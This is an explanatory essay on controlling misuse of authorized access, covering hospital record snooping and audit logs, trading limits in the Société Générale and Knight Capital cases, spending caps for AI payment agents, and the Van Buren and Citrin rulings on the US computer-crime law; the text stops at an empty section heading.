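In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital record system that relied heavily on overrides. They found that staff used the override too often, and in too many parts of the organization, for it to count as an exception. According to Yeng and colleagues' rounded figures for the study, about 45% of users had used the override, and staff had used it on about half of 100,000 patient records.

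Rostad and Edsberg concluded that auditing the log for misuse was not feasible. The log was huge, and many of the reasons in it were either standard phrases from a menu or too vague to check. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, which simulated a fictional hospital, similarly concluded that a large hospital could not feasibly audit every override, and that checking even a few percent of them would be a very large job.

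Routine use also makes each override weaker evidence of snooping. Suppose again that one access in a thousand is improper, and that a snoop always needs the override. If honest staff need it for only 1% of their accesses, about one override in 11 is improper, and a reviewer who reads them will find an improper one fairly soon. If honest staff need it for half of their accesses, only about one override in 500 is improper.

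People who see the same prompt every day also stop answering it carefully. Hospital Italiano de Buenos Aires introduced a similar system in July 2013. Doctors with a recent or scheduled appointment, nurses on the patient's ward and several other groups could open records without explanation, and everyone else had to choose a reason from a pop-up window or type one. Alassia and colleagues analysed 20.5 million accesses over the following year. About 15% of them required a reason, or more than 8,000 prompts a day.

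Staff typed their own reason about 1.06 million times, and 52% of these entries were nonsense or abbreviations with no clear meaning. In the second half of the year, staff typed reasons much less often. Alassia and colleagues suspect that many had switched to the menu option "patient under my care", which took only two clicks. The hospital did not check whether the patient was under their care.

The legible half of the entries was more useful. Nutrition staff accounted for about 204,000 of them, referrals for 132,000 and billing for 125,000. These people were doing ordinary work that the hospital's rules had overlooked. Rostad and Edsberg likewise found that the informative reasons in the Norwegian log showed how to improve permissions. If a hospital adds the missing rules, staff make fewer overrides, and the remaining ones deserve more suspicion.

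Since 2001, Norway has required hospitals to base access on decisions about a patient's care, such as admitting or examining the patient. In 2014, Hystad surveyed clinicians and system managers and took reports from the record database at Sørlandet Hospital in southern Norway. Staff still needed to use overrides extensively, and no one systematically followed up the long logs that resulted.

### Rules and anomaly scores

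Nobody can read the whole log, so an auditor needs a way to choose which entries to read. The simplest is a list of suspicious relationships. A program can flag an employee who opens the record of a colleague, a celebrity, or someone with the same surname or home address. Fabbri and LeFevre illustrate the celebrity rule with the hospital employees who looked at Britney Spears's record in 2008.

Such rules are easy to run and to explain to staff. But each one finds only the relationship it describes, and the computer has no record of most relationships. For example, there is no reason to think the Walgreen pharmacist shared a surname, an address or an employer with the customer whose profile she opened. The rules also flag legitimate access, since nurses sometimes treat their colleagues and many unrelated people share a surname.

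An anomaly score measures how unusual someone's behaviour is. One method that Fabbri and LeFevre describe compares each employee with others who open similar records, and gives a high score to those who differ most from their peers. This works well for detecting an employee who browses hundreds of records, but is much less useful for detecting one who behaves normally all year and then opens one neighbour's record, because a single access hardly changes the employee's overall pattern.

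An auditor also can't tell from a high score what is wrong. Siwicki reports in *Cybersecurity 'context' matters when protecting patient data, expert says* that Daniel Fabbri, who later founded a company that audits access to records, argues that hospitals should focus on the context of each access instead of the number of accesses. He has a commercial interest in that advice, but it follows from how most snooping differs from bulk theft.

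### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. If 1,000 of a hospital's 1,000,000 accesses are improper, a detector that catches 90% of the improper ones and wrongly flags 1% of the proper ones will raise 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones.

| | Accesses | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Proper | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |
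| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 | 989,110 |

The detector raises 10,890 alarms, and only 900 of them, about 8%, are real. In general, for N accesses of which m are improper, a detector that catches a fraction d of the improper ones and wrongly flags a fraction f of the rest gives:

share of alarms that are real = d × m ÷ (d × m + f × (N − m))

A detector that caught every improper access would raise this share only to 9%. Reducing false alarms would raise it far more. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag no more than 0.09% of proper accesses, which is a demanding standard in a hospital, where unusual events are routine.

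If an officer spends ten minutes on each alarm, 10,890 alarms take about 1,800 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person. The Michigan log contained about 4.5 million accesses in one week. At the same rates, the hospital would need about 200 full-time reviewers.

The calculation also shows why published accuracy figures can be misleading. Yeng and colleagues tested several detection methods on simulated hospital logs, and the best reached a precision of 0.998, meaning that 99.8% of the accesses it flagged were malicious. Precision depends on how common misuse is in the test data, so the same methods could be much less precise in a real hospital, where misuse is rare.

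### Explaining each access

Fabbri and LeFevre's program looks for a reason for each access, rather than for suspicious accesses, and leaves the auditor only those it can't explain. They reasoned that legitimate work usually leaves traces elsewhere in the hospital's database, such as an appointment or an order for an X-ray.

An explanation is a chain of database entries that connects the patient to the employee. Suppose Dr. Dave opens Alice's record. The program starts with Alice and finds her appointment with Dr. Dave, which completes the chain. If her appointment is with Dr. Mike, it doesn't explain Dave's access without another link, such as an entry showing that Mike and Dave both work in pediatrics.

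The program can find common types of chain by itself. It builds longer and longer chains from the patient, discards any type that accounts for less than 1% of the accesses, and keeps those that end at the employee. An administrator then approves the types that make sense.

Nurses were a problem at first, because the hospital scheduled appointments with doctors. Department codes did not help much, since doctors and the nurses who worked with them often had different codes. Fabbri and LeFevre therefore inferred working groups from the log itself. Two employees have a stronger link if they open the same patients' records, especially records that few other people open:

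link strength = sum of 1/n² over all patients whose records both employees opened

Here n is the number of employees who opened that patient's record. A record that only these two opened adds 1/4 to their link, while one that 50 people opened adds 1/2,500. A clustering program then divides the staff into groups whose members have strong links to each other. One group clearly matched the cancer center. Another matched psychiatric care and included medical students training there that week, which the department codes alone would not have shown.

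They tested the method on the week of Michigan data, which covered about 12,000 employees and 124,000 patients.

| Accesses tested | Evidence used | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| All | Appointment, visit or document with that employee, or an earlier access | 90% |
| First access to a patient | Appointment, visit or document with that employee | 11% |
| First access, seventh day | Also orders for tests, drugs and scans | 34% |
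| First access, seventh day | Also longer chains and working groups | 73% |
| All, seventh day | Appointments, visits, documents, earlier accesses and working groups | Over 94% |

The 94% overstates how well the method works, because most of the log consists of employees returning to records they have already opened, and the method accepts an earlier access as an explanation for a later one. It explained at most 73% of first accesses, which are the ones that need a reason. Part of the shortfall came from incomplete data, since a quarter of first accesses involved patients with no appointment, visit or document in the data.

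The method can also explain accesses that had no legitimate reason. To measure how often this happens, Fabbri and LeFevre created a fake log of the same size by pairing employees and patients at random. When the program used working groups but not orders, more than 90% of the first accesses it explained were real. When they added orders, the figure fell to 66%, so about a third of the explained accesses were fake. Real snoops would probably be harder to catch than these fakes, because they don't choose patients at random. A nurse who is curious about a patient on her own ward belongs to the same working group as the patient's doctor, so the program would explain her access by the doctor's appointment. This is a case of hidden purpose, and no chain of entries can show why she opened the record.

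If the seventh day was typical, the program would leave up to 270,000 accesses unexplained each week, many of them legitimate. The departments with the most unexplained accesses included anesthesiology and a nursing team that helped with intravenous lines throughout the hospital, whose work the data did not record patient by patient. A later paper, *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (Fabbri and Lefevre, 2013), added patients' diagnoses as another source of explanations. For example, a cancer diagnosis could explain an access by an oncology nurse.

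Explanations are most useful in combination with a detector, because removing explained accesses raises the proportion of improper ones among those that remain. Suppose a hospital first removes every access it can explain, and that this clears 94% of the proper accesses but also 20% of the improper ones. Of the million accesses in the earlier example, 59,940 proper and 800 improper ones remain. The same detector now raises about 1,320 alarms, and more than half of them, 720, are real. However, the hospital misses 280 improper accesses instead of 100. The 20% is only a guess, and the example assumes that the detector is no more likely to flag an unexplained proper access than any other proper access. In practice it probably is more likely to, because unusual work is also harder to explain.

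*Loggføring av aktivitet og kontroll av logger* (Hovind, 2025), a procedure that Sørlandet Hospital approved in November 2025, bases systematic checks on this kind of evidence: the employee's job history, the patient's history of stays and the decision that gave access to the record. An auditor can therefore see whether the employee worked in a department that was treating the patient at the time. The procedure also covers records opened from other organizations through Norway's national document-sharing service. As written, it addresses the lack of systematic follow-up that Hystad described 11 years earlier.

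### A warning by email

Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, studied what happens after a hospital catches employees snooping in patient records. Between January and July 2018, a monitoring system at a large academic medical center flagged 444 employees who had opened the records of patients they were not treating. The hospital later confirmed that none of these accesses was work-related or authorized by the patient. The software had allowed them, so in that sense they were valid.

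The hospital emailed 219 of the employees on the night of the access to tell them that it had identified them as opening a record without a known work-related purpose, and that doing so without authorization violated privacy. It sent no message to the other 225, and it disciplined nobody until the trial was over.

| | Warned by email | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Did it again by the end of July | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
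| Repeat violations | 4 | 326 |

If the warned employees had reoffended at the same rate as the others, about 88 of them would have done so instead of four. Chance can't plausibly explain such a large difference, but the paper is unclear about how the hospital formed the groups. The trial was nonrandomized according to the title, but according to the methods section, the hospital "randomly selected" the employees who got the email. If the selection was random, the warning almost certainly caused most of the difference, but if managers influenced it, they might have warned people who were less likely to reoffend anyway.

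The methods section also describes a statistical test of hospitals' Medicaid costs, which is unrelated to this trial and looks like a leftover from another paper. One of the researchers works for Protenus, a company that sells software for monitoring access to patient records. These are reasons to want a second trial at another hospital, and it would be cheap to run.

The same monitoring system also measured the outcome, so the four might not include a warned employee who asked a colleague to look up the record or waited for a plausible excuse to open it.

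Of the 326 repeat violations by employees who got no warning, 313 involved the same patient as the first. These employees apparently wanted to keep following a particular person, as the Walgreen pharmacist did when she reopened the customer's profile the next day. If an audit counts an earlier access as an explanation for a later one, it would clear nearly all of these repeats. A hospital that uses Fabbri and LeFevre's method should therefore accept a repeat only if it can also explain the first access.

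### Whether audits deter the first look

Audits come after the harm, and a hospital can't make a nurse forget a neighbour's diagnosis. Alassia and colleagues raise this objection to relying on audits themselves, and planned to restrict access to family doctors and registered care teams, with an emergency override for everyone else.

The usual reply is that audits also prevent harm, because employees know in advance that the log identifies them. Unlike a program, a nurse who snoops risks losing her job and possibly her license. The email trial gives this some support. Nearly everyone who received the warning stopped, even though it carried no punishment, presumably because they now knew someone was watching and feared what would come next.

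But the trial measured the effect on people the hospital had already caught once. All 444 had opened a record improperly at a hospital that prohibited it and had a monitoring system, so either the threat of an audit had not deterred them or they did not know about it. The trial does not show how many other employees were tempted but decided against it. A hospital could measure that by announcing its monitoring to some departments before others and comparing the number of first offences.

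Deterrence also depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a hospital reviews a random 2% of its overrides and always recognizes a false reason. An employee who snoops once has a 98% chance of escaping notice, while one who snoops 50 times has only a 36% chance (0.98 to the power of 50). Random checks therefore deter habitual snoops reasonably well, but only weakly deter someone who is curious about a single person. A prompt automatic email to everyone who opens a record without an apparent reason would reach both, though honest staff would receive many such emails and might learn to ignore them, as staff did with the pop-up window in Buenos Aires.

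Patients can help review access to their records. In Norway, they can log in to a national website and see a list of hospital employees who have opened their records, according to Helsenorge's *Patient records*. A patient may recognize a neighbour or a former partner's sister on the list, a connection that the hospital's computers have no record of. However, the lists can be long, and most patients won't know the name of the radiologist who read their scan. Fabbri and LeFevre originally developed their explanations so that a patient could click on an unfamiliar name and read why that person had opened the record.

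Regulators can also give hospitals a reason to read their logs. Before Sørlandet introduced its new procedure, Norway's data protection authority fined another hospital, Sykehuset Østfold, 750,000 kroner, according to IAPP's *Norwegian DPA issues NOK 750K fine over health data mishandling*. The hospital had failed to properly safeguard or monitor certain patient logs and had kept data longer than necessary. The authority concluded that the hospital had since set up access controls good enough to prevent a recurrence.

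## Trading limits, card limits and spending caps

An employer can limit how much an employee spends before somebody else checks. This restricts the damage even if the employer doesn't know whether the employee will spend the money honestly. By contrast, hospitals can't do much about snooping by limiting the number of record lookups, because a nurse needs only one to learn a neighbour's diagnosis.

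### The most that a limit lets through

Suppose a shop lets each clerk issue up to 10 refunds a day, of up to $500 each, and its accountants would notice false refunds after 14 days. The most that one dishonest clerk can take is:

maximum loss = cap per action × actions per day × days until detection

$500 × 10 × 14 = $70,000

The limit of 10 refunds a day is a velocity limit, which caps the number or total value of actions in a given period. It is a history-dependent rule, because the software has to keep track of the clerk's earlier refunds.

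The shop can halve the maximum loss by halving any of the three factors. Lower caps inconvenience honest clerks, who must call a manager more often, while faster detection mainly takes more of the accountants' time. The shop could also limit each clerk's refunds to a total of $1,000 a day. The maximum loss would then fall to $14,000, and a clerk could still issue an occasional $500 refund.

The time until detection is the least reliable factor because the shop can estimate it but can't enforce it. The typical fraud in ACFE's survey lasted 12 months. If a clerk took the maximum every day for a year under the original limits, the shop would lose $1,825,000. Several dishonest clerks would multiply that loss. Issuer A's monthly cap likewise limited each customer who kept the cashback on returned goods to about $50 a month.

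The formula gives a true maximum only if the software stops the action at the limit and the limit applies to the quantity that causes the loss. The bank Société Générale met neither condition fully and lost €4.9 billion.

### What Jérôme Kerviel was authorized to do

Jérôme Kerviel became a junior trader at Société Générale in 2005. He worked on the Delta One desk, dealing in turbo warrants. These let customers bet on the price of a share or index, and they end early if the price crosses a set barrier. He quoted prices for the bank's own warrants and hedged them by buying or selling something else whose gains would offset the bank's losses. From 2007 he could also trade competitors' warrants, again with a hedge. When a warrant ended early and left the bank exposed, he had to cover the position within hours, according to the appeal judgment reproduced by the Cour de cassation (2014), France's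 highest court for criminal and civil cases.

Jérôme Kerviel bet tens of billions of euros on index futures, which are contracts to buy or sell the value of a share index at a set price on a later date. Traders on his desk used the same contracts for hedging. *Mission Green* (2008), Société Générale's internal inquiry report, describes how he placed the bets and hid them. The inquiry found no sign that he had used anyone else's login without their knowledge.

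| Act | Did the computer allow it? | Was it within his authority? |
|---|---|---|
| Trading futures to hedge the bank's warrants | Yes | Yes |
| Trading competitors' warrants with a hedge | Yes | Yes, from 2007 |
| Making unhedged bets and closing them the same day | Yes | No, but his manager tolerated small ones |
| Holding unhedged bets worth billions for weeks | Yes | No |
| Recording fictitious trades and later cancelling them | Yes | No |
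| Entering "provisions" that changed his recorded earnings | Yes | No, this was normally an assistant's job |

The same-day bets made Kerviel's trading limits less clear than they should have been. His former manager said he had allowed bets of €1 million and later €5 million, while a colleague recalled seeing bets of €30 million to €50 million that management knew about. The appeal court accepted that managers had tolerated bets of 300 to 500 contracts, but ruled that this could not justify positions of billions of euros held for weeks.

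A single purchase of futures could be a hedge or a bet, so its purpose is hidden when the order is placed. But a hedge has a matching position, and the bank's software could look for one by the end of the day. The desk had a limit based on comparing the two positions.

### How fictitious trades satisfied the limit

From January 2007, the whole Delta One desk could carry no more than €125 million of market risk overnight. The bank measured this risk on net positions, so buying and selling equal amounts of the same thing cancelled out. This is sensible for a desk that hedges, because a trader who buys €1 billion of futures and sells €1 billion of similar ones has little to lose if prices move.

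Kerviel defeated the limit by recording sales that had never happened. Suppose he bought €30 billion of futures and recorded fictitious sales of €29.9 billion:

net position = €30 billion − €29.9 billion = €0.1 billion

gross position = €30 billion + €29.9 billion = €59.9 billion

The net position is €100 million, which is within the limit, but the bank stands to lose on the full €30 billion because the sales are fictitious. Those sales nearly double the gross position, but the bank had no limit on gross positions, nor on positions during the day. France's banking regulator, the Commission bancaire, criticized both omissions and fined the bank €4 million in a decision published in the *Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire* (2008).

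A real trade eventually produces a confirmation from the other party. Kerviel chose fictitious trades that would not need one for some time, such as those with a distant start date, with a subsidiary of the bank, or with the other party marked as "pending". He cancelled them before anyone asked for confirmation and entered new ones. Société Générale counted 947 of these trades. The appeal court counted 589, leaving out 358 that named no other party, some of which may have been booking errors.

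He also had to hide his profits and losses. On March 1, 2007, he recorded a purchase of 2,266,500 shares at €63 and a sale of the same number at €53. This created a fictitious loss of €22.7 million without changing the recorded position. The inquiry found 115 such pairs, nine false provisions and seven forged emails.

Kerviel's direct manager checked the desk's net position against the limit, and the inquiry found that he did this part of his job satisfactorily. In October 2007, the risk department reported a €10 million breach, which came from real overnight positions in three companies' shares. A week later, Kerviel's hidden futures position reached €30 billion.

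Limits in general share this weakness. A limit applies to a measured quantity that stands in for the harm, and people who know how the measurement works may be able to change it without reducing the harm. Before he became a trader, Kerviel had worked in the department that processed and checked trades, so he knew a good deal about the bank's controls.

A bank can make a trading limit more reliable by measuring positions from records that the trader can't alter. When Société Générale's investigators compared its records for January 18, 2008 with those of the outside institution that held its futures positions, they found 24 fictitious futures trades. The bank could also have stopped traders from entering their own trades, but the Commission bancaire noted that a project to do this had not yet reached Delta One. Kerviel told the investigating judge that he hid his positions to respect the "pseudo-limit"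 of €125 million, and that his managers would probably have made him close them if he hadn't. The net limit might therefore have worked if he had been unable to record fictitious trades, which supports the view that the permissions were badly written.

### Missed warnings and the second measure

Kerviel's manager resigned in January 2007, and the bank did not replace him until April. By the end of March, Kerviel had a hidden position of about €5.5 billion. His new manager had no trading experience and did not examine individual trades.

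Other people saw signs of trouble. In April and May 2007, accounting staff told senior managers about discrepancies that Kerviel had explained incoherently. In November, the futures exchange Eurex wrote to the bank and mentioned that he had bought 6,000 contracts, worth almost €1.2 billion, in two hours. He reported earnings of €25 million from trading competitors' warrants, but the inquiry could trace only about €3 million of his earnings to that activity. Four times, a manager raised Kerviel's reluctance to take holidays, but did not make him take any.

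According to Société Générale, staff who checked trades mostly followed their procedures, but no procedure covered cancelled trades or trades with distant start dates. A velocity limit on cancellations could have helped, because hundreds of unexplained cancellations by the same trader are harder to dismiss as mistakes than a single one. The regulator found that the bank had no system for noticing when one person accounted for many anomalies.

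A different check exposed Kerviel, one that banks have to run to calculate how much they could lose if a given trading partner failed to pay. At the start of January 2008, he changed the named party on eight fictitious trades from a subsidiary to an outside broker. The trades hid his profit, but they also made the bank appear to have an enormous exposure to that broker. Staff questioned him for days, and he answered with new explanations and forged confirmations. On January 19, the bank called the supposed trading partner and learned that the trades did not exist.

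By then he had bought about €49 billion of futures, almost 400 times the desk's limit and more than the bank's capital of €31 billion. The bank sold them over three days at a loss of €6.4 billion. His hidden €1.5 billion gain from 2007 reduced the total loss to €4.9 billion.

The courts convicted Kerviel of abuse of trust, fraudulently entering data and forgery, and sentenced him to five years in prison, two of them suspended. They rejected his argument that his superiors knew about his bets and tolerated them because they made money. The appeal court also held that abuse of trust did not depend on personal profit, since he had used the bank's equipment for purposes it had not assigned him. The civil courts were more critical of the bank. In 2016, the Versailles appeal court held Kerviel only partly responsible for the loss and ordered him to pay €1 million, about 0.02% of it, according to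 the Cour de cassation's (2021) judgment on his dismissal.

### Split payments and card velocity rules

A person can also get around a limit without recording anything false. Suppose a company requires a second signature on payments over $10,000, and an employee wants to pay $27,000 to a friend's business for work that nobody needs. The employee can ask the friend for three invoices of $9,000 each. Each amount is accurate and below the threshold, so the second signatory never sees the purchase.

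The company can respond by adding up all payments to the same supplier over 30 days, which would catch the three invoices if they arrived within that period. The employee could then spread them over three months or use several suppliers. However, a slower scheme gives the company more time to detect it, and each extra supplier requires another accomplice or invented firm that might attract attention. A reviewer can also look for clusters of payments just below the threshold, although some suppliers may legitimately charge $9,900.

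Card companies add up transactions in a similar way. A card velocity rule counts recent purchases on a card, or their total value, and declines the next one if the count is too high. For example:

decline if the card has already made 5 purchases in the last 10 minutes

Such a rule is useful against thieves who test a stolen card number with several small purchases before making a large one. An online shop could apply a similar rule to the number of different cards used from one device.

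The opposite error is to block an honest purchase because it is unusual. A woman who has just learned of a death in the family might buy six plane tickets in ten minutes, much as a thief would. As with alarms about hospital records, most of the blocked purchases will be honest, because fraud is rare. If one purchase in 10,000 is fraudulent, a rule that blocks 60% of fraudulent purchases and 0.5% of honest ones will block about 83 honest purchases for each fraudulent one. The card company may still find this worthwhile if the frauds are large and customers can easily get a blocked purchase through.

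Sending the cardholder a message asking whether a purchase is genuine works well against a thief who doesn't have the cardholder's phone. It is useless against an employee who misuses a company card, because the employee would be confirming their own purchase. The company would have to send the question to somebody else.

### Knight Capital and the market-access rule

US regulators require stockbrokers to put limits on their own trading software. In November 2010, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market-access rule, for brokers with direct access to an exchange. The rule requires controls that are reasonably designed to stop an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold. Brokers must set a threshold for each customer and one for the broker as a whole. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), they should also set finer thresholds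 where appropriate, such as by sector or security.

The controls must also catch orders that appear to be mistakes because they are duplicates or exceed limits on price or size. These limits apply to single orders and to orders placed over a short period, so the rule includes a kind of velocity limit.

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, showed in 2012 how much damage authorized software can do without such limits. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight was preparing for a new program at the New York Stock Exchange by installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one server, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

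The servers divided each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those out until they had filled the original. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that counted the shares already traded, and it never retested the old function. When the market opened on August 1, 2012, the new orders activated the old function on the eighth server. The server no longer detected when an order was complete, so it kept sending more.

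Knight received 212 customer orders that triggered the fault. In 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, acquiring $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and selling $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million. Nobody had misused anything, and the exchange had no reason to refuse orders from a legitimate broker. An effective limit would still have protected Knight, because limits work against accidents as well as theft.

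Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that received the unwanted shares, but it had not connected the account to anything that would stop orders automatically. If all the positions went into that account and grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit in about one second. Knight relied on staff to watch a screen that showed positions but not limits, and that lagged when trading was heavy. Staff saw the positions growing but could not quickly find the cause. They then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which spread the fault to those servers.

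Société Générale had mostly enforced a limit on the wrong quantity. Knight measured a suitable quantity but had no control that acted on it. The SEC also noted that Knight had no control to compare the orders leaving the system with those entering it. A rule that the software may never trade more shares than the customer ordered would have stopped the fault almost immediately, without a dollar threshold.

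Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in the first case brought under the market-access rule (SEC, 2013). The rule had applied to Knight for about a year, so adopting it was evidently not enough. Brokers still have to choose sensible limits, and some don't. In its *Market Access Rule* guidance, FINRA, which oversees US brokers, lists unreasonable capital thresholds for trading desks among the failings it has found.

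### Spending caps for AI agents

Payment companies have applied similar limits to AI agents since 2025. Visa Intelligent Commerce gives the agent a token that replaces the card number and works only for that agent. The user can limit how much the agent spends and which types of merchant it may pay, according to VentureBeat's *Visa launches Intelligent Commerce platform letting AI agents swipe your card safely*. Visa said it would use real-time transaction data to enforce the user's limits (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Mastercard announced its own program, Agent Pay, in April 2025.

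The two networks have since extended these programs through other companies. In March 2026, the payment processor Stripe announced that its tokens for agents would support both networks' programs (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). In June, Visa and OpenAI announced that agents in ChatGPT would be able to pay merchants that accept Visa, within limits the user sets (Universal Commerce Protocol blog). In the early rollout, the user must also approve each purchase, according to a comparison of agent cards by CoinGecko, a cryptocurrency data company.

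Eco's *AI Agent Spend Controls*, a guide from a payments company, sorts these controls by what they restrict: how much an agent can spend, whom it can pay, when its authorization is valid, and whether a person must confirm each purchase. A program can check the first three by itself. Confirmation involves the user, who knows what task they gave the agent. It is more useful here than for a company card, because the agent is not confirming its own purchase. But a user asked to approve dozens of small purchases may start to approve them without reading, as the hospital staff in Buenos Aires did with their pop-up window.

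A cap on each purchase gives little protection by itself, because agents work so quickly. Suppose an agent can spend up to $50 at a time and makes one purchase a minute. In a day it could spend:

$50 × 1,440 = $72,000

This is slightly more than the clerk in the earlier example could steal in two weeks, so the user also needs a cap on total spending. That cap should cover all copies of the agent together, since 20 copies with a limit of $100 each can spend $2,000.

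An agent can run up a large bill without making a purchase, because cloud companies charge for computing time and language model providers usually charge for the amount of text a model reads and writes. A business can set a monthly budget for each project and a quota on requests per minute. If exceeding the budget only triggers an email, the business has the same problem as Knight, because the agent can keep spending until somebody reads the email. An automatic stop avoids this, but it may shut down a service that customers depend on when demand is unexpectedly high. One compromise is to send a warning at 80% of the budget and stop the agent at a higher figure that the business could afford to lose.

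Spending caps also allow bad purchases that cost less than the cap. A user who asks for running shoes under $150 might get the wrong size, or a pair from a dishonest seller. Visa's service would restrict agents to products the consumer had already selected, according to IET's *Visa's AI service to let chatbots make purchases on behalf of consumers*. This would prevent more mistakes but leave the agent less to do. The card networks have not settled how much to rely on such controls. Visa's *Designing for autonomous payments* (2026) lists as open questions how banks can ensure trust when the user isn't present at payment, and how risk controls and disputes will have to change.

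### Harm that costs almost nothing

A spending cap protects against harm only when the harm grows with the amount spent. An agent that manages a company's email could send the company's entire customer list to the wrong address for a fraction of a cent. It could also delete a folder of contracts or insult an important client, and a budget of $100 a day would not prevent any of this.

The company can instead limit something closer to the harm. It could allow the agent to send 50 emails a day, each to at most 10 people and with at most 20 customer records attached. These quotas would stop the agent from sending the whole list at once and slow it down if it sent the list in pieces.

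A single email can do harm, and any quota that lets an agent send email has to allow at least one. For example, if the agent forwards a password-reset link to a stranger, the stranger may be able to take over the account.

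## A police officer's database search and the legal duty of loyalty

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) recounts how Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, was prosecuted over a single database search. Van Buren had asked a man named Andrew Albo for a personal loan. Albo secretly recorded the request and took it to the sheriff's office, and the FBI set up a sting. Albo offered Van Buren about $5,000 to look up the license plate of a woman he said he had met at a strip club, supposedly to make sure that she wasn't an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search from his patrol car with his own login, found a record the FBI had created, and told Albo he had information to share.

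Looking up license plates was part of Van Buren's job, so only his hidden purpose made this search a misuse. He knew from his training that policy prohibited personal use of the database.

Federal prosecutors charged the officer under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. A jury convicted him, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison. In June 2021, the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three.

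### Gates up or gates down

The CFAA punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or "exceeds authorized access". The second phrase means using authorized access to get or change information that the person is "not entitled so to obtain or alter". Both sides agreed that Van Buren could log in and look up license plates, but they disagreed about what "so" meant.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, held that "so" refers to the method already mentioned in the definition, which is using a computer that the person may access. An employee who can open Folder Y therefore doesn't violate this part of the law by taking a file from it, whatever the reason, but does violate it by taking a file from Folder X, which is off limits.

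The government argued that "so" also covers the circumstances of access. Under its reading, an employee could lawfully open a file to prepare for a meeting, then break the law by opening the same file for help with a résumé to send to a competitor.

The majority called its test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or can't enter a computer, or a particular part of it. This resembles an authorization check because it depends on who wants access and to what, but not why. The Court did not decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and workplace policies also count. Orin Kerr, a law professor whose work Barrett cited five times, had urged the Court to count only technical barriers, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*.

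The law's history supports the majority. The original 1984 version covered people who used their access "for purposes to which such authorization does not extend", which describes Van Buren's search well. Congress removed that wording in 1986. The CFAA also lets victims sue for "damage" and "loss", which it defines mainly as harm to computers and data, and Van Buren's search did no such harm.

The majority also worried about how many people would be criminals under the government's reading. Many employers allow only business use of their computers, so an employee who read the news on a work computer would violate the CFAA. The same reasoning could make it a crime to embellish a dating profile in violation of a website's terms of service. The government replied that it had prosecuted only serious cases, but its policy said only that prosecution "may not be warranted" for some violations of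 website terms.

The outcome could also depend on how an employer worded its policy. One police department might forbid officers to search a database for personal reasons, while another might forbid them to use the results that way. Under the government's reading, the CFAA covered only improper access, so the same search would be a crime in the first department but not the second.

### The dissent and the valet

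Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by two other justices, compared Van Buren to a valet. A valet may take a customer's car to park it but not for a joyride. Likewise, an employee may pull a fire alarm to warn of a fire but not to delay a meeting. In each case the person has permission only for a certain purpose, and Thomas argued that Van Buren was entitled to license-plate records only for police work.

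Property law supports this comparison. A neighbour who has a landowner's permission to draw water from a spring for his own use is trespassing if he enters to fetch water for somebody else. A police officer who can spend money from the department's account commits embezzlement by keeping some of it. The majority replied that Congress had not used the traditional terms of property law in the CFAA, and had passed it partly because older laws dealt badly with computers.

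Thomas also pointed out some odd results of the majority's test. If an employer bans everyone from the games folder, an employee who plays solitaire could be a criminal. But an employee at a credit card company who looks up an ex-wife's purchases would be safe if the company lets employees see such records when they suspect fraud.

The dissent gives the better account of what Van Buren did wrong. But its approach is a risky rule for criminal punishment, because employers and websites write purpose limits broadly and change them often. The majority's test is easier to follow, but it leaves serious betrayals to other laws, which may fail too. For example, a jury also convicted Van Buren of a type of fraud that covers bribery, but an appeals court threw out that conviction on separate grounds.

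### When disloyalty ends the authority

Fifteen years earlier, a federal appeals court in Chicago had taken almost the opposite approach in *International Airport Centers v. Citrin* (Posner, 2006). Jacob Citrin identified properties for a real estate business to buy. The business alleged that he decided to quit and compete with it, in breach of his contract. Before returning his work laptop, he erased everything on it, including evidence of his misconduct. He used a program that overwrote the files so that nobody could recover them, and the business had no copies.

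Citrin's contract allowed him to "return or destroy" data when he left. Posner thought this clause was probably there to remind departing employees not to spread confidential information, and that the business was unlikely to have meant that Citrin could destroy files it needed.

Posner held that Citrin's authority to use the laptop came only from his position as the company's agent, someone who acts on its behalf. When Citrin decided to destroy the files, he breached his duty of loyalty, and his authority ended. The laptop still worked as before, and the company did not know anything had changed.

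This approach considers purpose, but it makes authorization depend on a decision in the employee's mind, and which decisions count is hard to predict. The principle Posner relied on requires a "serious breach of loyalty". Printing a résumé at work presumably doesn't qualify, but many cases are less clear.

The federal appeals court for the western states rejected this reasoning in 2009, ruling that an employee had not violated the CFAA by emailing client lists and financial data to himself for personal use (Nutter, 2009, *Ninth Circuit Disagrees With Seventh Circuit Citrin Case*). In Van Buren's case, the Supreme Court rejected the broader view of the CFAA and listed the Citrin decision among those that had taken it. The Court did not expressly overrule Citrin, which involved a different part of the CFAA, about damage to files.

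### Rulings since Van Buren

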